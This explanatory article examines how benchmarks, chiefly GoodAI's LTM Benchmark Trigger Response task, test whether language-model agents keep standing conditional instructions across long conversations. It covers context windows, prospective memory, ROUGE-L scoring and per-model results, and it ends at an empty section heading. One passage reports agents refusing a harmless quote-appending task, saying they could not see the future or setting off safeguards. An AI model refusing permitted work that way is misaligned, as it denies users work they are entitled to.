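# Testing whether language-model agents keep standing "whenever X, say Y" instructions across a long conversation

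## What does keeping a "whenever X, say Y" instruction require of an assistant?

A standing conditional instruction is a rule that a user gives an AI assistant once, to follow each time a named condition occurs until the user withdraws it. People give such rules in ordinary chat, such as "whenever I paste an error message, explain it before you fix it" or "whenever I mention a price, convert it to euros." To test whether an assistant keeps a rule, researchers state one, talk about other things for thousands of words, and then make the condition occur, usually more than once.

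*Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the LTM Benchmark, a set of conversational memory tests from the company GoodAI, gives a worked example. The user tells the assistant to say "Here is a tissue for you" whenever they sneeze with "Achooo!". The assistant confirms, and the conversation moves to other topics. The user later sneezes three times, with unrelated talk before each sneeze. The assistant gives the correct reply the first two times, but the third time it says "Bless you!" and goes on to discuss colds and common allergies.

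If an assistant has been told to answer sneezes with a particular phrase and says "Bless you!" instead, the failure is easy to overlook. "Bless you!" is a normal, fluent and friendly reply, and an assistant that had never received the rule would probably say something similar. Only someone who remembers the rule can tell that the required phrase is missing.

The sneeze is the trigger, the message or event that meets the rule's condition, and each sneeze is one trigger presentation. The unrelated talk is distractor content. The third reply is a miss because the trigger occurred and the required response did not follow. If the assistant had offered a tissue to a user who only mentioned the weather, that would have been a false alarm. The compliance rate is the share of trigger presentations that receive the required response, here two out of three.

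### What a model carries from one reply to the next

The large language model that writes an assistant's replies keeps no running record of a conversation. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". To keep the conversation coherent, the software around the model sends the earlier messages again with every new one. When the third sneeze arrives, the model receives one long text, with the rule near the beginning and "Achooo!" at the end, and has to produce a fitting continuation using only that text and what it learned in training.

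The context window limits how much text the model can take in, and *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counts the model's reply towards that limit. The window is measured in tokens, short chunks of text that may be a whole word or part of one. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) equates 100,000 tokens with about 75,000 words and announces an increase from a window of 9,000 tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* now lists a million tokens for its leading models, or roughly 750,000 words at the same rate, and the sneeze rule takes up perhaps two dozen of those tokens.

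A long enough conversation outgrows any context window, and the software then determines what happens to the rule. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages first, which can remove a standing rule before it is triggered, since users often state the rule early and the triggers come late. Other systems replace earlier messages with a summary, as Anthropic's chat product does for many paying users when a conversation nears the limit. The rule then survives only if the summary preserves it as an instruction. A summary that said only "the user joked about sneezing" would lose it. Other systems return an error, as Anthropic's developer interface does when a request to one of its older models is too long for the window.

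Castillo-Bolado and colleagues use "memory span" to mean the number of tokens of conversation that one test's messages cover. When the span exceeds the model's context window, they write, the relevant information is "simply lost". Llama 3 70B, one of the models they tested, had a window of 8,000 tokens, so without help it could not act on a rule given 32,000 tokens earlier, however good it was at following instructions. A model can also fail to follow a rule that is inside its window, because accuracy and recall degrade as the text grows, an effect Anthropic calls "context rot".

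Much of the research is about agents, a word that covers a wide range of systems. In *PM-Bench*, Liu and Gabriel (2026) mean models that browse, write code, use tools and act over many turns. The LTM Benchmark requires only that an agent communicate in written English and send one reply to each message it receives. A bare chat model qualifies, and so does a model with a memory system, which is software that stores parts of the conversation and puts them back into the context window later. A memory system can bring back a rule that has left the window, but it has to retrieve the rule at the right moment, and the word "Achooo!" may be its only cue to do so.

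### How a standing rule differs from similar requests

To keep a standing conditional instruction, an assistant must give the specified response every time the condition is met, however often that happens, until the user withdraws the instruction. Three other kinds of request look similar but have different requirements.

| Request | When the agent must act | How often | What prompts the action |
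|---|---|---|---|
| "Whenever I sneeze, say: Here is a tissue for you" | At each sneeze | Every time, until the user withdraws the rule | The sneeze, which does not mention the rule |
| "From now on, answer in Spanish" | In every reply | Every time, until the user withdraws the rule | Any message at all |
| "Add this quote to your third reply" | At one later reply | Once | The agent's own count of its replies |
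| "What did I ask you to say when I sneeze?" | At once | Once | The question, which names what to recall |

An assistant following an always-on rule, such as the Spanish one, doesn't have to recognise a trigger or hold back when the trigger is absent. Each Spanish reply also stays in the conversation as a reminder for the model to continue from. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, draws a related contrast within a single reply. A ban on commas applies to every token, whereas an instruction to end with a set phrase applies only after the model has written hundreds of tokens about something else. When models also had to solve an arithmetic problem, they followed the comma ban far more reliably than the closing-phrase instruction. The sneeze rule is more like the closing phrase because it requires no action for long stretches.

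The request about the quote also stays inactive until it is due, but the agent carries it out only once. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues tested it separately, with the quote due anywhere from the second to the eighth reply, and the most common failure was a miscount, usually by one. An agent that adds the quote one reply late has remembered the request but got the timing wrong. The tissue rule requires no counting, but it applies to every sneeze, and an agent that treats it as complete after the first has misunderstood it.

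The question about the past is the easiest to confuse with a test of the rule. A user who asks what the assistant should say after a sneeze has already pointed to the rule, which a user who only sneezes has not done.

### The steps of compliance

To follow the sneeze rule from beginning to end, the agent has to do seven things, and it can fail at any one of them while doing the others correctly.

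1. Take in the rule as an instruction for later, and not as an invitation to offer a tissue now.
2. Keep the rule available, so that its text or a faithful copy is in the context window when the sneeze comes.
3. Recognise the trigger, which means connecting "Achooo!" with the rule and not treating it as small talk.
4. Produce the required sentence, even though another reply would be more usual.
5. Do so again at the next sneeze, and the one after.
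6. Stay silent about tissues otherwise, for example when the user says that a sister has a cold.
7. Stop when told, after which a sneeze calls for an ordinary reply again.

The last two matter because an agent that offered a tissue in every message would never miss a sneeze, and a test that counted only misses would give it full marks. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes cases in which the earlier concern no longer applies and the agent should not mention it. Liu and Gabriel's benchmark simulates a week, during which a deferred task can likewise stay active, be completed, change or lapse.

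Different failures can also produce the same reply, so the transcript of a missed sneeze cannot show which one occurred. The model might say "Bless you!" because the rule had dropped out of its context window, because the rule was still there but the model did not connect the sneeze with it, or because the habitual answer to a sneeze overrode the required one. Zhang and colleagues call the loss of the earlier information a "retention failure" and distinguish it from a failure to recognise that the moment calls for action.

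Psychologists divide the human version of this task similarly. *Prospective Memory*, a handbook chapter by Bayen, Rummel and colleagues, describes a four-phase model in which a person forms an intention, retains it, initiates the action and carries it out. Later work splits initiation into noticing the cue, retrieving the intention and coordinating it with whatever the person is already doing, partly because people sometimes notice the cue and still do not act. An assistant also has to coordinate when a message contains a trigger along with something else, as in "Achooo! Anyway, can you fix this formula?" The four-phase model covers carrying out a single intention. A standing rule also requires the assistant to respond each time the trigger appears, hold back when it does not, and stop when the user withdraws the rule.

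### Remembering to do something

These divisions rest on a distinction between two kinds of remembering. Retrospective memory is recalling earlier information when someone asks for it. Prospective memory is carrying out an earlier intention at the right later moment, without being asked. Uttl (2008), in *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging*, gives the example of a driver who plans to buy groceries on the way home and must remember the plan when the supermarket comes into view, with no one pointing it out. Recalling which groceries to buy is then retrospective memory, so most prospective tasks involve some of both. Uttl also distinguishes habitual prospective memory, in which the same plan must come back every time its cue appears, as with a medicine to take each evening. The sneeze rule is closest to this type.

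The classic laboratory task, from Einstein and McDaniel (1990), *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory*, required people to act on an intention while busy with something else. According to Meier (2019), in *Toward an Ecological Approach to Prospective Memory?*, participants memorised lists of words for immediate recall and also had to press a certain key whenever a particular target word appeared in a list. The target appeared three times, to make the measure more reliable. Like the sneeze test, the task combines an instruction given in advance, an absorbing activity, and a cue that arrives without comment. Such experiments are usually scored by the proportion of targets that get the correct response, which is the human counterpart of the compliance rate.

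Einstein and McDaniel compared young and old adults and expected the old to do much worse, since participants had to remember the intention on their own initiative. Across two experiments, the older group did worse on tests of retrospective memory but no worse at remembering to press the key. People's scores on the two kinds of task were also not reliably related. They took this as a sign that the two kinds of task differ in basic ways.

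Later work has cast doubt on the finding about age. Maylor, Darby and colleagues (2002), in *Prospective Memory Across the Lifespan*, point out that the older participants had shorter word lists to memorise, which made their other activity easier. Uttl, reviewing two decades of studies, concludes that prospective memory does decline with age, and attributes the contrary reports partly to small samples and to tests so easy that both age groups scored near the maximum. Three targets are also very few for a reliable measurement. In one study that Uttl cites, which used a similar task, reliability was 0.12 with six cues and 0.62 with thirty. But adding too many cues turns the task into one of staying alert, because people who meet a cue every half minute tend to keep the plan in mind throughout.

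The number of different cues also seems to matter. In *Age-related deficits in prospective memory*, Einstein, Holland and colleagues found an age difference when they gave people several different target words, but not when they presented one target several times, as in the sneeze test.

The distinction is better supported than the result about age. Bayen and colleagues cite several later statistical studies that found the two kinds of memory to be related but separate abilities. Maylor and colleagues demonstrate the difference more plainly. They asked people to name 120 famous faces and circle the trial number whenever the person wore glasses. The youngest group, with a mean age of 20, circled the number for 77% of the faces with glasses, and the oldest, with a mean age of 76, for 26%. Afterwards almost everyone could repeat the instruction correctly, so people had generally remembered the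 rule even when they failed to act on it.

The behaviour of an assistant that answers a sneeze with "Bless you!" can fairly be described in terms of prospective memory. Mittal calls the pattern in language models a "functional analog", and the comparison doesn't extend much beyond function. A person's plan leaves awareness and has to come back, whereas a rule inside a model's context window is part of the input to every reply, so it is unclear what would count as its leaving or returning. Deletion at a token limit has no close human parallel. Psychologists also disagree about how people manage the task. Bayen and colleagues review one theory that a person must always devote some attention to watching for the cue, and another that the cue can also bring the intention back by itself. A model could match people's performance without working in either way.

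## How does the trigger-response test work?

The sneeze example comes from Trigger Response, one of eleven tasks in the LTM Benchmark. Each test normally has four scripted messages. The first states a rule, using the template *Whenever I {trigger} then say: "{response}"*, and each of the other three contains the trigger. The agent earns credit for every trigger it answers with the required sentence.

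Castillo-Bolado and colleagues prepared seven scenarios for the template, each with its own trigger and response. A standard run of the benchmark includes three tests from each task, so an agent receives three trigger rules and a total of nine triggers. The software picks the scenarios and can pick the same one twice. GoodAI's *LTM Benchmark* (2024), a progress report on an early version, lists as a flaw that an "illness" scenario came up twice. If each pick is random and independent, three picks from seven include a repeat about 39% of the time. A run with a repeat tests fewer distinct rules, and the conversation may already contain the repeated rule and the agent's earlier answers.

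### Spreading four messages over a long conversation

A program called the tester plays the user. Its opening message announces a "Long-Term Memory benchmark" and tells the agent to "answer extremely briefly", with short confirmations where no answer is needed. This warns the agent that its memory is being tested, which a user mentioning a rule in passing would not do. Short replies also make scoring easier because they are simpler to compare with the required sentence.

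All the tests then take place in that one conversation, and the memory span sets how many tokens each test should cover. GoodAI's *A Standardization Release*, which introduced the setting, describes it as a target. The software tries to spread each test over at least 90% of the span without exceeding it, and shows a warning if a test overruns. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues used spans of 2,000, 32,000, 120,000, 200,000 and 500,000 tokens. They chose 120,000 and 200,000 based on the context windows of two of the tested models, GPT-4 (128,000 tokens) and Claude 3 Opus (200,000).

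A test can control its timing by pausing after a message until the conversation has covered a certain percentage of the span. An earlier version of the benchmark based these pauses on the percentage of all tests that had finished, which gave only rough control over distance.

The paper reproduces the file for a test in which the user keeps changing names. The file has six messages, which waits place at 0%, 18%, 36%, 54%, 72% and 90% of the span. The same even spacing would put the sneeze rule at 0% and the three sneezes at 30%, 60% and 90%. In a 120,000-token span, the sneezes would come about 36,000, 72,000 and 108,000 tokens (roughly 81,000 words) after the rule. In a 2,000-token span, the last sneeze would come only 1,800 tokens after the rule.

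Actual positions are less regular because the software treats waits as approximate. In their conference slides, Castillo-Bolado and colleagues show a test with messages at 1%, 23%, 36%, 55%, 78%, 90% and 98%. To compare spans, they copied the test files and changed only the target length, so an agent faces the same rules and triggers at 2,000 tokens as at 500,000.

The third trigger is always the farthest from the rule, which makes it harder. It is also the only one that follows two earlier triggers, and this may make it easier, because the agent can copy its correct answers to them if those are still in its context window. The test cannot separate the two effects because it never places a first trigger as far from the rule as the third one.

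### Filling the gaps

Most long tests fill the thousands of tokens between one sneeze and the next with text that serves no other purpose. In *Introducing GoodAI LTM Benchmark*, Castillo, Davidson and colleagues (2024) explain that they interleave different tests to reduce this filler. Between two sneezes, the user may add carrots to a shopping list, tell a joke and announce a new favourite colour. Those messages are distractors for the sneeze test, but they are also part of three other tests, so the researchers pay for less filler. The saving matters because long conversations are expensive to run. The paper's experiments cost about $7,200 and took 142 hours.

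A scheduler, the part of the software that decides which message to send next, follows four rules:

1. It never runs two incompatible tests at once, meaning tests whose messages could interfere with each other.
2. It keeps sending messages from the same test until that test ends or asks to wait.
3. When a test ends or waits, it looks first for a paused test that is ready to continue, and starts a new one only if there is none.
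4. If no test can continue or start, it forces the conversation forward, either by moving the clock or by sending filler.

For the sneeze test, the scheduler sends the rule and receives the agent's confirmation. The test then pauses while the scheduler switches to the shopping list or the joke. Once the conversation has covered enough of the span, the sneeze test is ready to resume, and the scheduler sends "Achooo!" at the next opening. Moving the clock helps only with tests that depend on time, such as a question about which joke the user told two hours ago, so a test that requires more conversation needs filler.

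The filler comes from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions. The tester sends a batch of questions with their answers and asks the agent to list the answers, which is a deliberately easy task. In early trials, agents that received long stretches of text without a task tended to disengage and then fail questions they should have been able to answer. A filler message can be up to 4,096 tokens long, so it would take about eight messages to fill a 30,000-token gap that contains no other test.

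The scripts contain the same number of messages at every span, so most of the extra length at 500,000 tokens has to come from filler trivia. A long-span test therefore measures whether an agent keeps following a rule through a lot of repetitive, undemanding trivia, interrupted by messages from other tests. Following the rule through 500,000 tokens of varied conversation might be harder or easier.

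When the test is run on a bare language model, the software can also write the model's replies to the filler, because the correct list of answers is predictable. It adds each list to the conversation as though the model had written it. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues introduced this mode to avoid paying for thousands of trivial replies, assuming that the model would have given the same ones, and they report that the task was trivial for every model they tested. The mode is unsuitable for an agent with a memory system, which has to run internal processes on each message. In a comparison that uses this mode, the memory agent therefore answers all the trivia itself, while the bare model is given a history of correct lists that it didn't write.

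Before repeating a task later in the conversation, the tester sends a reset statement telling the agent to forget or disregard the previous test. The second trigger rule therefore comes after an instruction to drop the first. In the favourite-colour task, some agents retrieved an old reset statement when asked for the colour and replied that they did not know it. A memory system could make the same mistake with a trigger rule by applying an old reset to a rule the user gave afterwards.

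Two agents never have quite the same conversation, even with identical test files. The scripts and the scheduler's decisions are deterministic, but an agent that writes long replies uses up the span faster and receives less filler. Each agent's earlier replies also stay in the conversation and can influence its later ones.

### Scoring a reply

The benchmark begins with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that researchers often use to compare machine-written summaries with human ones. An exact-match test would fail an agent that followed the sneeze rule but added something, such as "Bless you! Here is a tissue for you."

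ROUGE-L depends on the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. Other words may come between them. If the required sentence has *m* words, the reply has *n* words and their longest common subsequence has *L* words, then:

- recall = *L* / *m*, the share of the required sentence that appears in the reply;
- precision = *L* / *n*, the share of the reply that belongs to the required sentence;
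- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2*L* / (*m* + *n*).

The required sentence "Here is a tissue for you" has six words. The reply "Bless you! Here is a tissue for you" has eight, and all six required words appear in order. Recall is 6/6, precision is 6/8, and F1 is 12/14, or about 0.86. The same calculation for several possible replies, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, gives these scores:

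| Reply to the sneeze | Words in reply | Longest common subsequence | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Here is a tissue for you" | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| "Bless you! Here is a tissue for you" | 8 | 6 | 0.86 |
| "Here is a problem for you" | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| "Bless you!" | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The required sentence followed by 40 words about allergies | 46 | 6 | 0.23 |

Word overlap is not enough to tell whether an agent obeyed the rule. In the last two rows, an agent that obeys and then talks at length about allergies scores slightly lower than one that only says "Bless you!", which shares the word "you" with the required sentence.

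If a reply scores below the pass mark, the benchmark sends it to GPT-4 turbo with the required sentence to check whether the reply contains that sentence. If it does, GPT-4 turbo copies out the passage containing the sentence, and the software recalculates ROUGE-L on that passage alone. For the long reply about allergies, the passage would be the six required words, and the score would rise from 0.23 to 1.00.

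The paper does not state the pass mark or list all seven scenarios, so rebuilding the test exactly would require the code and test files that GoodAI published with it. The table gives some idea of a sensible mark. At 0.80, "Here is a problem for you" would pass the first stage, although it offers no tissue. A mark of 0.90 would reject that sentence with little harm to wordy but correct replies, because the second stage removes the extra words before scoring the replies again.

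The second stage can also give credit wrongly, because GPT-4 turbo sees neither the rule nor the sneeze and is asked only to find a sentence. An agent that asked "Did you want me to say 'Here is a tissue for you'?" would probably get full credit. Such replies are unlikely to have affected the results much, since GoodAI found that agents usually repeated the required text exactly or with very slight changes. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues also checked the automatic scores manually and corrected some, and the scoring problems they describe all come from other tasks.

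In a test with three triggers, each trigger is worth a third of a point, so the test can score 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The benchmark averages the three tests in a task, and each of the eleven tasks contributes at most one point to the total. One correct response to a trigger therefore adds a ninth of a point to a total out of eleven. Early versions gave different tests different numbers of points, but GoodAI changed this because several runs of one simple test could count for more than a single hard one. With equal weighting, an agent could fail every trigger and lose only one point, so the total score is a poor measure of how well it follows standing instructions.

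### Remembering when to act without a trigger

The benchmark's other test of prospective memory asks the agent to add a quote to a later reply, identified by its number rather than by a trigger. The tester recites a line from a well-known figure such as Aristotle or Helen Keller, then tells the agent to append it to, say, its third reply, counting the reply to this instruction as the first. For example, the agent might answer "Noted" in reply one, acknowledge the user's new name in reply two, and name a favourite colour in reply three, where the quote belongs.

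The third message contains no cue that the quote is due, so an agent that doesn't count its own "Noted" will add the quote one reply too late. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues also saw agents add it one reply too early. Models whose software marks the boundaries between messages with special tokens struggled most. The researchers suggest that such tokens may be too rare in training data for models to count them well.

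No agent passed an early version of the task, which used invented quotes from invented people. Some refused, saying they could not see the future, and others tried to write several unrelated statements at once and attach the quote to one of them. GoodAI later switched to real quotes because the invented ones set off almost every agent's safeguards. These agents failed before counting became an issue, so a score of zero on the quote task may result from a miscount, a refusal or a misunderstanding.

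The benchmark also scores replies differently. After the due reply, it checks that the quote appears in that reply and in no earlier one since the instruction, so an agent that recited the quote every time would score zero. The trigger test has no check for early responses.

### What the trigger test leaves out

The trigger test scores only the replies to the three triggers, so false alarms don't lower the score. An agent that constantly offered tissues might lose points on other tasks, such as shopping lists or names, because several of them require a strict answer format that an extra sentence could break. Tests in the benchmark can already register a callback, a check that keeps running on later replies. The researchers give the example of a callback that checks whether an agent keeps answering in Spanish, and a similar one could count unwanted offers of tissues.

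The script also contains no deliberate near misses, such as a user who mentions a sister's sneezing or asks how to spell "achoo". An accidental one occurred in a version of the sneeze test with no distractors, where the rule named "Achooo!" but the later messages said "Achoo!", with one "o" fewer. An agent built on Claude 3 Opus correctly pointed out that this was not the trigger it had been given. Most people would want the tissue anyway, so it can be hard to say where a trigger ends. A test with planned near misses would need to settle such questions in advance.

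The test also doesn't check whether an agent stops following a rule when told to. The reset statement tells the agent to disregard the old rule, but the tester never sends a sneeze afterward to check whether it has. If the same scenario comes up again, the user has already restated the rule, so a tissue is again the right response.

The trigger's wording makes the rule much easier for the agent to find. The sneeze rule quotes "Achooo!", a distinctive word that a memory system can match when it searches for similar text. GoodAI designed a different task, about coded messages for a secret meeting, to defeat that kind of search. Its final question shares little wording with the information needed to answer it. A trigger rule could be made harder in the same way, for example by asking for a tissue whenever the user seems to have a cold.

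A miss is also hard to interpret because the tester never asks the agent afterwards what the rule was. Zhang and colleagues therefore pair their scenarios with matched recall questions to compare remembering a rule with acting on it.

In March 2024, GoodAI described the task as "not very difficult" and suggested giving an agent several triggers at once, then testing them throughout the conversation. The agent would have to remember the rules and keep them apart, and it could fail by answering one trigger with the response meant for another. The published test cannot detect that mistake because only one rule is in force at a time.

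## What did agents score, and why did they often miss the third trigger?

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues count Trigger Response among the easiest tasks in their benchmark. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered every trigger when the tests ran alone and at memory spans of 2,000, 32,000 and 120,000 tokens. In the same runs, it scored zero on the quote task, the benchmark's other test of prospective memory. Models without a memory system still missed many triggers, especially at long spans, and the researchers noticed that they often answered two correctly and then missed the third. At the longest spans, the misses probably happened because the rule had left the context window. Some models also missed triggers while the rule was still in the window, for reasons that are much less clear.

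The results date from 2024, and all these models now have successors, so the results are more useful for studying how a standing rule fails than for estimating how often it fails now. The sample is also small: each model received only nine triggers per setting, three in each of three tests, and the detailed scores cover a single run. A test score of 0.7 means the model answered two of the three triggers, and 0.3 means it answered one.

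### Alone and interleaved

In the simplest setting, the tester ran each test without distractors, so the three triggers came right after the rule. In the other settings, it interleaved the tests and added filler. Each cell below gives how many of the three triggers the model answered in the first, second and third test. "All" means it answered all nine, and "none" means it answered none.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Alone | 2,000 span | 32,000 span | 120,000 span |
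|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 turbo | 128,000 | all | all | 3, 2, 1 | all |
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | all | all | 3, 3, 1 | all |
| GPT-4o-mini | 128,000 | all | all | all | all |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | all | all | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | all | all | all | all |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,000 | all | 3, 0, 0 | none | none |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 16,384 | 1, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 2 | none | none |
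| Mixtral 8x7B | 32,000 | 0, 3, 0 | none | none | none |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 65,536 | 0, 0, 3 | 3, 3, 2 | none | none |

The five models with context windows of at least 128,000 tokens answered all 45 triggers both when the task ran alone and when it was interleaved with other tasks over a span of 2,000 tokens. But GPT-4o's total for the whole benchmark fell from 7.6 out of 11 to 5.9 out of 10 with interleaving.

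These models scored perfectly on the rules alone, so they understood the rules and were willing to follow them, which makes the later misses easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues build a similar check into TriggerBench. A leading model must solve each case when only the earlier information and the trigger remain, and the trigger by itself must not produce the right response. The sneeze rule should easily meet the second requirement, since hardly any model would offer the exact tissue sentence without the rule.

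More surprisingly, the same five models missed eight of 45 triggers at 32,000 tokens but only two at 120,000. All five also scored higher on the whole benchmark at 120,000 tokens. If the rule's influence simply faded with distance, they would have done worse at the longer span.

Crowding may be one reason. When the same messages fit into a shorter span, a 128,000-token window holds more material from finished tests. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues saw models mix up information from different repetitions of a task, particularly models with long windows. But crowding should be worst at 2,000 tokens, where these models made no mistakes. Perhaps old material causes mistakes only when the current rule is some distance back, or perhaps the difference between eight misses and two is partly luck.

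The other four models failed in less orderly ways. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, answered all nine triggers when the task ran alone but only three at 2,000 tokens, all of them in the first test. Its other benchmark results were similar. It scored on the first test of six tasks and earned almost nothing on any second or third test. A 2,000-token span fits within its 8,000-token window, so the rule should still have been available. But the whole conversation contained thirty tests and was probably far longer than the window. At some point Llama seems to have become unable to handle it at all, which is a much broader failure than forgetting one instruction.

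GPT-3.5 turbo and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B did better when the tests were interleaved. At 2,000 tokens, each answered eight of nine triggers, compared with five for GPT-3.5 turbo and three for Mixtral when the trigger test ran alone. A weak model may find it harder to treat a sneeze as a new trigger when it comes straight after another sneeze. The surrounding tests might also have encouraged short, literal answers. At 32,000 tokens and above, all four of these models scored zero on every trigger test.

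### When the rule leaves the window

If the three triggers fall at about 30%, 60% and 90% of the span, as estimated earlier, each trigger's distance from the rule is that percentage of the span. If the distance is greater than the model's context window, the rule could not still have been in the model's input when the trigger arrived.

With a span of 200,000 tokens, the third trigger comes 180,000 tokens after the rule. GPT-4o could take in only 128,000 tokens, so by then the rule was no longer in its input. The table below repeats the calculation for several other cases.

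| Model and window | Span | Distance of the three triggers from the rule | Triggers with the rule in the window | Triggers answered in each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 128,000 | 120,000 | 36,000; 72,000; 108,000 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| GPT-4o, 128,000 | 200,000 | 60,000; 120,000; 180,000 | 2 | 2, 3, 2 |
| GPT-4 turbo, 128,000 | 500,000 | 150,000; 300,000; 450,000 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, 200,000 | 200,000 | 60,000; 120,000; 180,000 | 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
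| Claude 3 Opus, 200,000 | 500,000 | 150,000; 300,000; 450,000 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 150,000; 300,000; 450,000 | 3 | 3, 2, 3 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo, 16,384 | 32,000 | 9,600; 19,200; 28,800 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, 65,536 | 32,000 | 9,600; 19,200; 28,800 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 |

The result for Claude 3 Opus at 500,000 tokens fits the calculation best. Only the first trigger falls inside its 200,000-token window, and it answered exactly one trigger in each of the three tests. The assumed spacing could be somewhat wrong without changing the prediction, as long as the first trigger comes before the 200,000-token mark, 40% of the way through the span, and the second comes after it.

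GPT-4o's result at 200,000 tokens fits the calculation almost as well. Its window covers 64% of the span, so the third trigger falls well outside it and the second falls inside by only 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o-mini has the same window and got the same scores. But in the second test, both models answered all three triggers, one more than the calculation allows.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose window could hold the rule at every span, answered 53 of its 54 triggers across the six settings, missing one at 500,000 tokens. This is good evidence that a large enough window removes most of the problem on this task. But the model did much worse on other tasks, with a total score of 6.1 out of 11 at the same span, so its trigger scores don't show that it handles long conversations well in general.

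The calculation does not match the weaker models' results. Mixtral 8x22B should have had the rule in its context window for all nine triggers at 32,000 tokens, yet it answered none. Its benchmark total at that span rounded to 0.0, so the problem affected every task. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues suggest that the conversational format was the main obstacle, especially for open models, which worked better on short, clean prompts.

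They also state that most misses on the trigger task happen after the instruction has fallen out of context. The calculation supports this, since about two-thirds of the missed triggers across all nine models and all settings came when the rule should have left the window. But the four models with the smallest windows account for most of those. The five models with larger windows missed at least 14 triggers while the rule was still in context, so those misses must have another cause.

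### Misses with the rule still in view

Claude 3 Opus accounted for eight of the 14 misses. It missed no triggers at a span of 2,000 tokens, three at 32,000, two at 120,000 and three at 200,000. The last trigger is about 29,000 tokens from the rule at the 32,000-token span and 180,000 at the 200,000-token span, but this sixfold increase in distance made no visible difference. Performance dropped somewhere between 2,000 and 32,000 tokens, then got no worse until the rule left the context window.

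Claude's scores were also oddly regular. In all six tests at 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, it got exactly two of the three answers right. If Claude had missed each trigger at random one time in three, the chance of exactly one miss in a test would be 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)², or 4/9, and the chance of that happening in all six tests would be (4/9)⁶, or about 0.8%. This calculation calls for some caution because it uses only the two spans with the most uniform scores. Still, it suggests that the misses were tied to a particular place in the test, most likely the third trigger, given the pattern the researchers describe.

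The scores alone are not enough to confirm that agents often missed the third trigger, because a score of 0.7 means a model missed one trigger but doesn't identify which. If position made no difference, a third of single misses would fall on the third trigger. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues call the pattern "common" but give no count. They published the complete log of every run, so anyone could count how many single misses fell on the third trigger.

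By contrast, GPT-4o at 32,000 tokens answered every trigger in the first two tests but only one of three in the third. At 120,000 tokens, it answered all three in the third test. The rule and triggers were the same and the distances were almost four times as long, so neither wording nor distance can explain the two misses. GPT-4 turbo's scores at 32,000 tokens also fell from test to test, from 1.0 to 0.7 to 0.3. By the third test, each model had been given two earlier trigger rules and told to disregard them, which may have made the current rule harder to pick out.

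The scenario probably mattered too. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at 200,000 tokens and Claude at 120,000 all scored 0.7, 1.0 and 0.7 on the three tests. GPT-3.5 turbo and Mixtral 8x7B also did best on the second when the tests ran alone, with no distance involved. All the settings used the same test files, so the second rule may have been easier, perhaps because its required response was close to what a model would have said anyway. That could also explain how GPT-4o answered a third trigger after the rule had left its context window.

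Newer models also break instructions that they can see. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models developed ideas over several turns from a brief that contained fixed constraints. When asked, they could restate the brief with 97.3% accuracy, even in conversations where their ideas had broken it. In the runs where a model drifted from the brief under added pressure, the first sign appeared by the second turn 72% of the time and by the third turn 95% of the time. So a model can depart from an instruction long before the conversation's length becomes a problem. However, those constraints applied to every reply and the conversation pushed against them, whereas the sneeze test's instruction to offer a tissue applies only after a sneeze and meets no such pressure.

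### What repetition adds

Apart from distance, the first two triggers could also affect how the model responds to the third. They could help by giving it examples to follow, or harm by giving it mistakes to copy or making the third trigger look like the start of a new subject.

A model with a fixed chance of answering each trigger is a useful baseline. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show how errors accumulate over a long task. If the chance of success at each step is *p*, the chance of *t* successes in a row is *p*ᵗ, which falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(*p*) steps. A model with an 80% chance of answering each trigger would have only about an even chance of answering three in a row, even though its compliance rate never changes.

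Some late failures are therefore expected even if repetition has no effect. But an agent with a fixed 80% chance of answering each trigger would fail early more often. Its first miss would come at the first trigger in 20% of tests, at the second in 16% and at the third in about 13%. If agents really do tend to answer twice and then fail, a fixed failure rate can't be the only cause.

#### Earlier correct answers

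Once the rule has left the context window, the earlier exchanges may still be there. If they include two sneezes, each followed by "Here is a tissue for you", a model could respond correctly to the third by continuing the pattern. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues saw this kind of pattern completion throughout the benchmark. Early replies strongly influenced later ones, and a good strategy at the start, such as repeating the whole shopping list after every update, often carried over to all later repetitions of the task. Models also copied less helpful features, including reluctant answers and a growing number of spaces at the start of a reply.

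But the trigger scores suggest that a few distant examples are not enough to keep an agent following the rule. When Claude 3 Opus reached the second trigger in the 500,000-token run, the rule had left its context window, but its answer to the first trigger, about 150,000 tokens back, was still there. Its score of 0.3 on all three tests implies that it failed to copy that answer. In the 200,000-token run, GPT-4o still had two earlier answers in its window at the third trigger, about 60,000 and 120,000 tokens back, yet it missed one trigger in two of the three tests. Both cases assume that the models answered the earlier triggers correctly, as the window calculation predicts.

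The shopping-list strategy works better because each reply repeats all the information needed for the next one. GoodAI noticed that Claude's habit of repeating the list kept the full list in context even in the 500,000-token run. A reply to a sneeze repeats only the required sentence, without the instruction to say it after every sneeze, and a single exchange could easily look like ordinary kindness.

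#### Earlier mistakes

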